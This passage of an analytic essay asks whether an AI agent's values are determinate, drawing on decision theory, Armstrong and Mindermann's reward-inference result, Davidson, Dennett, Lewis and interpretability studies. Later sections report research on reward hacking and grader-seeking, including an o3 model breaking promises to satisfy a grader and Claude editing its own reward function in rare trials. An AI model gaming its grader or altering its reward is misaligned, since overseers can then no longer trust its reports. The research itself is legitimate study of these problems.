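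The assumption that beliefs and values are independent is a stronger objection to the Jeffrey–Bolker change, which Elliott doesn't discuss. At the fork, the new probability is P × (1 − U/2), so we can't translate the agent's belief about reaching the city without knowing how much it values the city. Anyone who thinks beliefs and values are separate causes will reject the new description for this reason. Jeffrey and Bolker's own theory gives less support to the assumption. Every proposition in the theory divides into further possibilities, so its utility always depends on how likely the agent thinks those possibilities are. As Broome emphasises, the theory has no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief.

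In an appendix, Elliott concedes that the general form of the criterion depends on how one matches the items in the two theories, and that artificial ways of matching them might make other descriptions equivalent. Elliott dismisses these as formal curiosities. This isn't a serious flaw if the criterion is meant to spell out what realists are committed to, as Elliott says it is. But it means the criterion can't be used to persuade a constructivist to give up constructivism.

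### Valuing X and expecting X

Consider an AI agent that copies every file before editing it, which lowers its utility by 5 each time. It might assign a probability of 1 in 10 to an edit going wrong and a utility of −100 to losing the file, or a probability of 1 in 100 and a utility of −1,000. The expected loss without a copy is 10 either way, so the agent makes the copy. With matching adjustments to its other utilities, it will make the same choices throughout.

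For a constructivist, "the model values the files highly" and "the model believes that accidents are likely" are two ways of describing one disposition to protect files. Each is true relative to a convention about how much of the disposition to attribute to values and how much to beliefs, so two researchers who use different conventions aren't disagreeing about the model. A realist holds that at most one of the two descriptions is right. A numerical realist might expect to find the figure 0.1 or 0.01 in the model, whereas a structural realist would look for something that functions as a probability, in whatever format the model uses. Both need evidence beyond the model's choices. They also have to allow for mistakes by the model, since different values can explain the same choices if we assume a different kind or degree of irrationality, just as they can if we assume different beliefs.

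Constructivists can accept that some claims about the model's values are factual. If "the model values X" means that it prefers X to not-X, the claim survives the Jeffrey–Bolker change, because every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. Claims about relative likelihood can change. At the fork, the city and the village were equally likely on the original description, but on the new one the village is one and a half times as likely as the city. Only propositions that the agent would regard as neither good nor bad news keep their probabilities, provided the scale sets the utility of what is certain at 0.

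Claims that one improvement is worth "twice as much" as another also become less secure. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the ratio of two improvements is a fact about the agent. Without such lotteries, the ratio can change with the description. For example, the step from village to city is half as large as the step from swamp to village on the original utilities, but 1.25 times as large on the new ones. A comparison of all four utilities stays the same. On both descriptions, the ratio of the swamp-to-city step to the bandits-to-city step is 1.125 times the ratio of the swamp-to-village step to the bandits-to-village step.

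## No fact about values without an assumption about rationality

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after losing a lot of sleep. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to show that what we infer she wanted depends on which mistakes we assume she makes. If we assume she underestimated the work, as people usually do, we would infer that she wanted to finish on time. If we assume she overestimated it, we would infer that she wanted to finish even later. If we assume she gives too much weight to the short term, we might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system trying to help her might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

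An exchange between beliefs and values, like the one in the farm example, still assumes that the agent does what it thinks is best. Without that assumption, we can infer much less from its behaviour.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so the observer would learn nothing new by watching the agent for longer.

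For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

The cleaning robot, with its discount factor of 0.9, tries the door when it is in the hall and cleans when it is in the kitchen. Its designers would say that it wants clean floors and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of a reward function and a planner that fit any policy equally well, and a fourth pair that reverses both parts of the designers' explanation.

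| Planner | Reward | What the robot supposedly wants | How well it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for cleaning the hall, 2 for the kitchen | Clean floors | As well as possible |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else | To do what it does | As well as possible |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else | As badly as possible |
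| Indifferent: follows the same policy for any reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | All policies are equally good |
| Minimises the return | −1 for cleaning the hall, −2 for the kitchen | No cleaning | As badly as possible |

The greedy planner needs its odd reward function to leave the hall. With the designers' rewards, it would stay there forever, because cleaning the hall gives an immediate reward of 1 and trying the door gives none.

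Someone who wants to help an agent cannot find a policy that is tolerable under every reward function. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

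Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the returns of its best and worst policies, and suppose the helper's policy has a return of v under R. Its regret is best − v. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best one, so the helper's regret is v − worst. The two regrets add up to best − worst, so at least one of them is at least half the gap. For instance, if the robot starts in the kitchen, the best return is 20 and the worst is 0. A helper whose policy achieves 15 has a regret of 5 if the robot's reward is for clean floors and 15 if it is for dirty ones.

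More observation often resolves uncertainty about rewards. If we know that an agent plans perfectly, we can watch it in many environments and narrow down its reward function until little more than its zero point and unit are undetermined. But the uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains after all such experiments, because the planner can be different for every task.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

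Scientists can always fit strange hypotheses to their data, and they usually reject them in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has two steps:

- Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can turn it into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
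- Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs by adding a few lines.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest compatible pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 200, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200 bits. The reversed pair differs from the original only by two minus signs, so its complexity is also within c of the original's.

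These results hold only for some programming languages. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the few steps above are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The restriction is mild, since any ordinary language can apply a function and insert a minus sign.

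Two pairs of "comparable" complexity need not be equally probable. Simplicity is commonly turned into probability by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so an advantage of only ten bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. But this doesn't give us a reason to favor the intended pair over its reversal. Which of them is ten bits shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter expression for "largest" or for "smallest", which has nothing to do with the agent.

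Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is far more complex than the degenerate ones, which would make simplicity a misleading guide. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to say how strong it is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choices in a well-known puzzle about lotteries are rational. A reasonable decomposition of someone's behaviour would therefore contain information about the interpreter that isn't in the behaviour.

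The conjecture is more plausible for people than for the cleaning robot. The shortest program for the robot's policy might well use the numbers 1 and 2 to work out which actions lead to the most cleaning. The indifferent pair would keep those numbers in the planner and set the reward to zero. One could fairly object that this only relabels the robot's values, but that objection doesn't show that the robot is for cleaning rather than against it.

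Other measures of simplicity also fail. The greedy planner is slow because it has to rerun the policy for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that removes the delay. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we can use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

### A different kind of indeterminacy

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter. Similarly, potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, and even the Jeffrey–Bolker exchange of beliefs and values preserves the ranking of propositions. But changing the planner can reverse the ranking. If we count all compatible pairs of planner and reward as equally good descriptions, they have only the policy in common, so no claim about what the agent values holds in all of them. "It values X more than Y" was factual for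 von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent only because their theory assumes that an agent chooses what it prefers.

Reversing both the sign of the reward and the assumption that the agent maximises it can be harmless. Engineers often give a controller a cost to minimise, and an engineer who assigns a robot a cost of −2 for cleaning the kitchen isn't saying that it hates clean kitchens. Putnam's objection to rival geometries applies here, because a "reward" that an agent reliably minimises is what everyone else calls a cost. The reversed pair therefore either restates the original or, if it is taken to mean that the robot wants the opposite, misuses the word "want".

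Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker game is harder to dismiss. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. She can lose only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and neither planner is absurd. To find out which explanation is right, we would normally look at how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would tell us, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people work.

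The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. An advertisement might be so powerful that everyone who sees it buys the product. We could say that the viewers are still rational and now want the product, or that their wants haven't changed and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Both accounts predict the same sales, but the advertiser has manipulated the viewers only under the second.

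Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and conclude that people must share such assumptions without having learned them from observation. Philosophers had been asking about the status of these assumptions since the 1970s.

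### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker without a dictionary and without knowing what she believes. Suppose Karla points at a fox and utters a word. The word may mean "fox", or it may mean "dog" and she has mistaken the fox for a dog. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we should choose meanings so that as many as possible of the sentences she accepts are true by our own judgment.

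Values enter at an earlier stage, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reconstruct in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Without yet knowing what Karla's sentences mean, the interpreter observes which of two she would rather have true. From the pattern of her choices, the interpreter identifies her expression for "not both" and can then define the other logical words. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory then supplies her degrees of belief and desire, so the interpreter knows which sentences she accepts and can begin to translate them.

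Davidson's principle of charity is to interpret a creature as largely rational. He held that being interpretable in this way is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so a creature that nobody could interpret as largely rational would have no desires at all, rather than bizarre ones. This rules out, without any experiment, the robot that always acts against its own wishes. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might remain, and compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

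Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this comparison understates the remaining freedom. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker change, one description may give two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If Karla accepts whatever she thinks more likely than not, she accepts a different sentence under each description. Charity then starts from different data and can lead to different translations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theories that determine the probabilities more tightly don't solve the problem, because they either require more coherence than ordinary people have or rely on facts about preferences that the interpreter could not get from physical information alone. Their objection assumes that there is a fact about which sentence Karla finds more likely, so it doesn't work against a constructivist.

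A simpler worry is that charity depends on the interpreter. Three people with different beliefs and desires, each trying to interpret Karla as right by their own standards, will arrive at three different interpretations. The meanings of "belief" and "desire" may require that somebody apply some such standard, but the choice of a particular standard looks more like a convention, even if everyone in a community shares it.

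### Dennett and patterns worth predicting

We could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually easiest to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that anything counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

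Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think having a certain belief is like having a certain virus, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wanted to keep something of both. We can describe a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay exactly where it is, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already. The greedy pair has the same defect, since "the robot wants to do whatever it does" is useful only if we already know what the robot does.

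*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the test of usefulness more exact. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. The description may leave some exceptions, so one observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a more detailed pattern with few. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could therefore attribute quite different beliefs to the same person, and that no deeper fact need settle which interpreter is right.

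On this view, we can discover that assuming something is rational predicts its behavior well, and that one set of attributed desires predicts it better than another. The assumption itself is a method that anyone may decline to use. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have objected, often intemperately, to the idea that having a mind could depend on a stance we are free to adopt. But we are not free to decide whether the stance works. It helps us predict what chess computers will do and adds nothing to our predictions about lecterns.

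Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a more serious difficulty. Dennett's test favours short descriptions, but the reversed pair is about as short as the original and predicts the same behaviour. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes from the start that the agent is rational, so they never consider the reversed pair. The stance therefore cannot provide evidence that the agent isn't systematically working against its own wishes.

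### Lewis and natural contents

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how we could find this out in practice. David Chalmers has since raised the same problem for AI systems.

Two of Lewis's six principles place the main constraints on the values we ascribe to Karl. The rationalisation principle requires the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him to give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity requires them to be ones he could reasonably have, given his life. A good interpretation might attribute to Karl our way of learning from evidence and our basic values, then explain his different beliefs by his different evidence and his different desires by his different beliefs.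 Lewis also allowed for differences in upbringing, as when one person has learned to like raw eel and another hasn't.

For Lewis, Karl's beliefs and desires are by definition whatever states more or less conform to the principles. The claim that almost every human being has such states is empirical, though so well confirmed that we take it for granted. On this account, we could discover that a machine has no values, but not that it has values and always acts against them.

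*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) shows that the principles still have to rule out many perverse interpretations. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in everything Karl ever observes or does, and differ only in things he never observes. If we swap the probabilities and values that Karl supposedly attaches to these two worlds, the new interpretation fits his behaviour just as well, whatever evidence he receives. By making the same swap for other pairs of worlds, we can turn a sensible interpretation into one on which Karl wants everything he never observes to be horrible.

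Lewis's remedy was to prefer natural contents. Some properties, such as being green, mark real similarities between things, while others are artificial combinations. We should not say that someone has a basic desire to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis applies the same idea to "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. Everything a pupil has done may fit both, but the pupil intends to add, because addition is more natural. Someone can intend to quadd, but only by doing something that fits addition badly.

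Natural properties might also fill a gap in the argument about simplicity by determining which programming languages are reasonable. Lewis already uses them to fix the vocabulary in which we compare the simplicity of scientific laws. A reward for "whatever the robot in fact does", spelled out state by state, would probably count as artificial. But dirty floors are as natural as clean ones, so the preference for natural contents doesn't exclude the reversed pair, and only the rationalisation principle does.

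Lewis held that a preference for natural contents is part of what it is for a state to have content at all, so we don't learn from psychological research that people mostly want natural things. This answer requires a distinction between natural and artificial properties that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. People who doubt that such a distinction exists will regard the preference as a habit that human interpreters share.

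Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis by comparing beliefs and desires to temperature. Karl's beliefs and desires are inner states with causes and effects, and we label them with contents much as we label temperatures with numbers. Principles of "fit" make the labels reflect the causal relations. When several labellings fit equally well, further principles about what it is reasonable to believe and want select one, much as we choose a zero and a unit for temperature. The analogy supports Lewis's realism about the states themselves, but it makes the tie-breaking principles look conventional. It is also imperfect, because a perverse labelling changes whether Karl wishes well or ill to people he will never meet, whereas the choice of zero doesn't change which of two days was warmer.

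According to Elliott, critics often overlook how much irrationality Lewis allowed. Lewis requires people to be only roughly rational, and he takes a state's meaning to depend on the role it normally plays in members of the same kind. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of that model. It means the same in a defective unit, even though it has other effects there. We can therefore recognise one individual's errors by comparing it with others of its kind, which gives the planner some content of its own. The comparison doesn't help with errors that the whole kind shares, or with a system that is the only one of its kind.

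If several interpretations tie for best, Lewis suggests that we may accept only what they agree on. This is the test of invariance again, applied only to the descriptions that the principles haven't excluded. Lewis did not expect two interpretations to tie by satisfying every principle perfectly, and wrote that a proof that they could would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Lewis called this a "credo", and it is hard to see what could count against it.

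### Learning the planner

Engineers who want a machine to infer people's goals have to choose an assumption about how rational those people are. Most assume that people choose perfectly or are Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grids with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and half of the twelve also acted with random noise. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and adjusted the network and the rewards until together they reproduced the agents' behaviour.

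Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, and combined this with one of two other assumptions. In one version, the network first learned from tasks whose rewards the researchers already knew, which resembles Lewis's assumption that we know roughly what people want. In the other, the network started as a nearly perfect planner and adapted from there, which resembles the assumption that people are roughly rational.

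Each method's score was the reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the rewards the method inferred. On average, the perfect planner collected 67 percent of the maximum when the method assumed perfect choice and 80 percent when it assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Learning a planner instead raised the average to 89.5 percent with some known rewards and 86 percent with a nearly perfect starting point. With neither, the average was 2.6 percent.

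The methods that gave the best predictions were not the ones that found the right rewards. Shah and colleagues also tested how often each method predicted an agent's next move after they had rearranged the walls. These are the results for the agent that planned perfectly:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of a good planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
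| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, nearly perfect at the start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because several moves are often equally good. Still, the method whose rewards were almost worthless predicted the most moves, as expected if a planner can make up for any error in the reward. This result is awkward for anyone who judges attributions of desire only by how well they predict behavior, as the intentional stance seems to recommend.

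For the perfect agent, learned models of the planner also did about ten percentage points worse than the exact model, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. They recommended combining data with what we already know about human biases. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time and computing power in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult to carry out and assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

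The assumption can be that the agent is irrational in a particular way. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from the irrational agent than from the rational one.

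## Inner workings settle what behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the cleaning robot does or would do, but not how it works. A realist about values would say the observer lacks the most useful evidence. Two programs can produce the same behaviour by different computations, and a computation may fit one explanation of the behaviour better than the others.

### One policy, three programs

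A programmer could give the robot a two-entry table that has it try the door in the hall and clean in the kitchen. She could instead store three numbers (1 for cleaning the hall, 2 for cleaning the kitchen, and 0.8 for the chance that the door opens) and have the program calculate which actions bring the highest return. Both programs produce the same behaviour, so someone who only watched the robot couldn't tell which one it was running.

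An engineer who can edit the memory could find out quickly. If she changes the 2 to a 1, or the 0.8 to 0.1, the calculating robot stays in the hall because the kitchen is no longer worth the wait at the door. The table contains no such numbers to change. If the program also learns from experience, she can tell the 2 and the 0.8 apart, since repeated failures at the door will lower the 0.8 but not the 2. A realist can take this as the difference between a value and a belief.

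Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because it concerns what the policy alone determines. One can count the stored 1 and 2 as part of the planner and set the reward to zero. But the engineer could replace those two numbers without changing the search for the best actions, and it is hard to see what a reward function would be other than a list like that.

Another program might store −1 and −2 and look for the lowest total. Those numbers are costs, and their minus signs are only notation. But some questions of sign are factual. In the poker example, Alice either wants money and thinks Bob probably lacks the tens, or wants to lose and thinks he has them. If Alice were a program, we could tell which is true by looking up its estimate of Bob's hand when it called.

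### Reading goals from a computation

The numbers inside a neural network aren't labelled, so somebody has to work out what its internal states represent. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes what this would involve for beliefs and goals. Davidson's interpreter had to work from behaviour, and Lewis's had all the physical facts. Chalmers's interpreter starts from the computational facts, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs), inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The ideal result would be a "thought log", which for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

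Identifying a system's objective takes more than knowing which concepts are active. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing killing humans or not killing them. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because the system might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of principle for deciding what an internal state represents. One kind is based on what the state correlates with, so a unit that responds to cats represents cats. The other is based on what the state makes the system do. A classic example is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks some version of this is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. We therefore still assume rationality when we look inside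 the system, but we use it as a rule for labelling inner states, and the labels have to fit the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

Chalmers assesses four current methods, and none of them yet reads off goals reliably:

| Method | What researchers do | Difficulty with goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupt the input, restore the original activations in one place at a time, and see where this brings back the right answer | Handles one known fact at a time, such as where the Eiffel Tower is |
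| Probing | Train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a proposition is true | Needs known right answers to train on |
| Sparse autoencoders | Re-encode the activations so that only a few of millions of units are active, and see what each unit responds to | Finds concepts more easily than propositions or attitudes |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that the model writes out | The written reasoning may be false or leave things out |

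Probing a network for its goal is particularly difficult because the method needs right answers to check the results against. Researchers who probed an Othello-playing network for its representation of the board could compare the result with the real board, but there is no equivalent check for a goal. Chalmers also notes that desire, unlike probability, has no obvious absolute scale, so utility may come down to comparisons. A complete thought log might then contain a probability of 0.8 for a belief but only rankings and ratios for desires.

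### Why the training reward is not an answer key

The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a company cannot infer a system's objective just from knowing which reward it used in training. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek button presses unless thoughts about the button helped to produce the act. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, and it has a reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something other than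 rubbish.

TurnTrout argues that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the highest return, but they assume conditions that real training doesn't meet. For example, a robot can't try every possible action at least once, because it would soon destroy itself.

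Reward shaping supports the same conclusion. Engineers add shaping terms to make the system learn faster, not to indicate that each step is good or bad in proportion to its new reward.

Others disagree about how far the argument extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. TurnTrout accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. Part of the dispute goes away if we distinguish the quantity a learning algorithm increases from the quantity the finished policy pursues, which may be the same but can't be assumed to be.

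In a later essay, TurnTrout withdrew one of the original arguments, which relied on the assumption that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, when its goals are forming. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. TurnTrout still expects most models to exploit loopholes in their tasks without caring about the reward signal itself, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

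*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that an AI's behaviour could score highly in training whether it pursues reward, follows a mixture of context-dependent habits, or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal. These hypotheses all share that justification, so the training reward leaves open much of what behaviour leaves open. Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. TurnTrout notes that it may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI.

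*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate two of the possible motives. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task by any means. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

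The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The researchers had first tried documents about a single authority, but these didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please, because the model inferred that the other authorities would agree. When the documents described authorities that disagreed, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please.

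This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. It doesn't show that o3 is what TurnTrout calls a "reward optimizer", a model that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

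The method also assumes that the documents change a model's beliefs and not its values. Since both copies read about the same two authorities and two preferences, a general effect of reading about honesty can't explain the gap between them. A constructivist could still say that the training produced two different dispositions to break promises, and that there is no further question about which part of the model changed. To answer the constructivist, a realist needs evidence from the network itself. Højmark and colleagues cite some from Anthropic, whose researchers pushed the activations of Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

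### Looking for values in the activations

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the expected return from it, which is a prediction rather than a desire. Two recent studies that report value representations in language models found something closer to such a prediction than to a desire.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether a model would solve a problem. They discarded the neurons that mattered least to the probe and found that fewer than 1 percent were enough for the prediction. To test whether the model itself relied on these neurons, they set the top 1 percent in a single layer to zero. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tried. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at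 74.6 percent. They also tested recall of facts in one layer, where zeroing the top neurons hardly changed it.

The researchers call these results preliminary. A probe trained on other answers might pick out different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing such neurons could do a lot of damage whatever they represent.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these conversations and subtracted its average activations just before a paragraph satisfied the rule from those just after, which gave a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the model's activations while it worked on mathematics problems made it less likely to go back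 and correct itself, and subtracting it made the model more likely to do so.

Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from lists. The share of trials in which that word scored highest along the axis rose from 21 to 36 percent, but raising a listed word's score didn't make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course and not the word's desirability, which could also have explained the rise. The intervention thus separated belief from value, at least for this one representation.

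In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report a direction that does influence choices. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's description. The model's choices served as the right answers that Chalmers said were missing. The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities.

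The researchers call the probe's weights a preference vector. When they added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, they could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

They also checked whether the vector merely tracked what a task was about. With no special instructions, harmless responses scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When the model had to play an evil character, the harmful ones scored 1.2 points higher. In that role-play, a probe trained on a separate program that encodes only the text still favoured the harmless responses, though by less than it had without the instructions. The vector therefore seems to follow the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, and to reverse when those preferences reverse.

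The same vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) similarly reports that language models make diverse evaluative judgements along one dominant dimension. These results are awkward for a realist who treats beliefs and values as independent causes of choice. The engineer could edit the robot's 2 without changing its 0.8, but if a network uses one dimension for both "true" and "good", some edits will change both. The network may still represent beliefs and values separately elsewhere, but that has to be tested empirically.

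### The network's own redundancies

Networks, like reward functions, have parts that we can change without changing what they compute. For example, some units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If such a unit outputs 4 and the next layer multiplies this by 3, the result is 12. If we double everything that feeds into the unit and halve the weights on its output, it outputs 8, the next layer multiplies this by 1.5, and the result is still 12. We can also swap two units, along with all their connections, without changing what the network computes. So when we say "unit 17 has an activation of 8", both the 17 and the 8 are conventional, like the number in a Celsius reading.

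This affects what we can conclude from the value neurons. In Xu and colleagues' study, a neuron is one coordinate of the list of numbers that a layer passes on. We could rotate the coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights so that the network gave the same answers, but the information that was in 1 percent of the coordinates would then be spread over nearly all of them. Its concentration in a few neurons is therefore a fact about this set of weights, not about the computation that all equivalent networks share. Removing the same information from the rotated network would still do the same damage.

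Redundancies of this kind need not be a problem for a realist, because they leave the roles of inner states unchanged. Relabelling the units doesn't affect which states respond to evidence or which make the system more likely to choose an option. These roles are enough to determine which of the two motives Alice has, or whether a system stores a reward or a table of actions. We can also use them to distinguish beliefs from values, if the network has parts that play the two roles.

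A harder problem arises when one network contains several candidates for the same role. Gilg and colleagues report that multiple probes at right angles to each other track the model's preferences on ordinary tasks. They claim to have shown that a preference vector exists, not that there is only one. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, their probe predicted choices even better than on Gemma, but steering with it didn't have the same effect, so a direction that predicts preferences well may not control them. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes two partly separate mechanisms, one for the values a model expresses by default and one for those a prompt asks for. Amplifying neurons shared by both mechanisms made the model express the values more, but so did amplifying neurons found in only one.

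A realist can reply that a system's utility is the joint effect of several mechanisms. But then we need a rule for combining them, and if we choose the rule because it best predicts the system's choices, we are relying on behaviour again. Chalmers doesn't claim that beliefs and goals give the only good explanation of what an AI system does. An algorithmic description may predict the system's behaviour better, while a description in terms of goals may be easier to understand and capture patterns that the algorithmic one misses.

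### A critic that learns only differences

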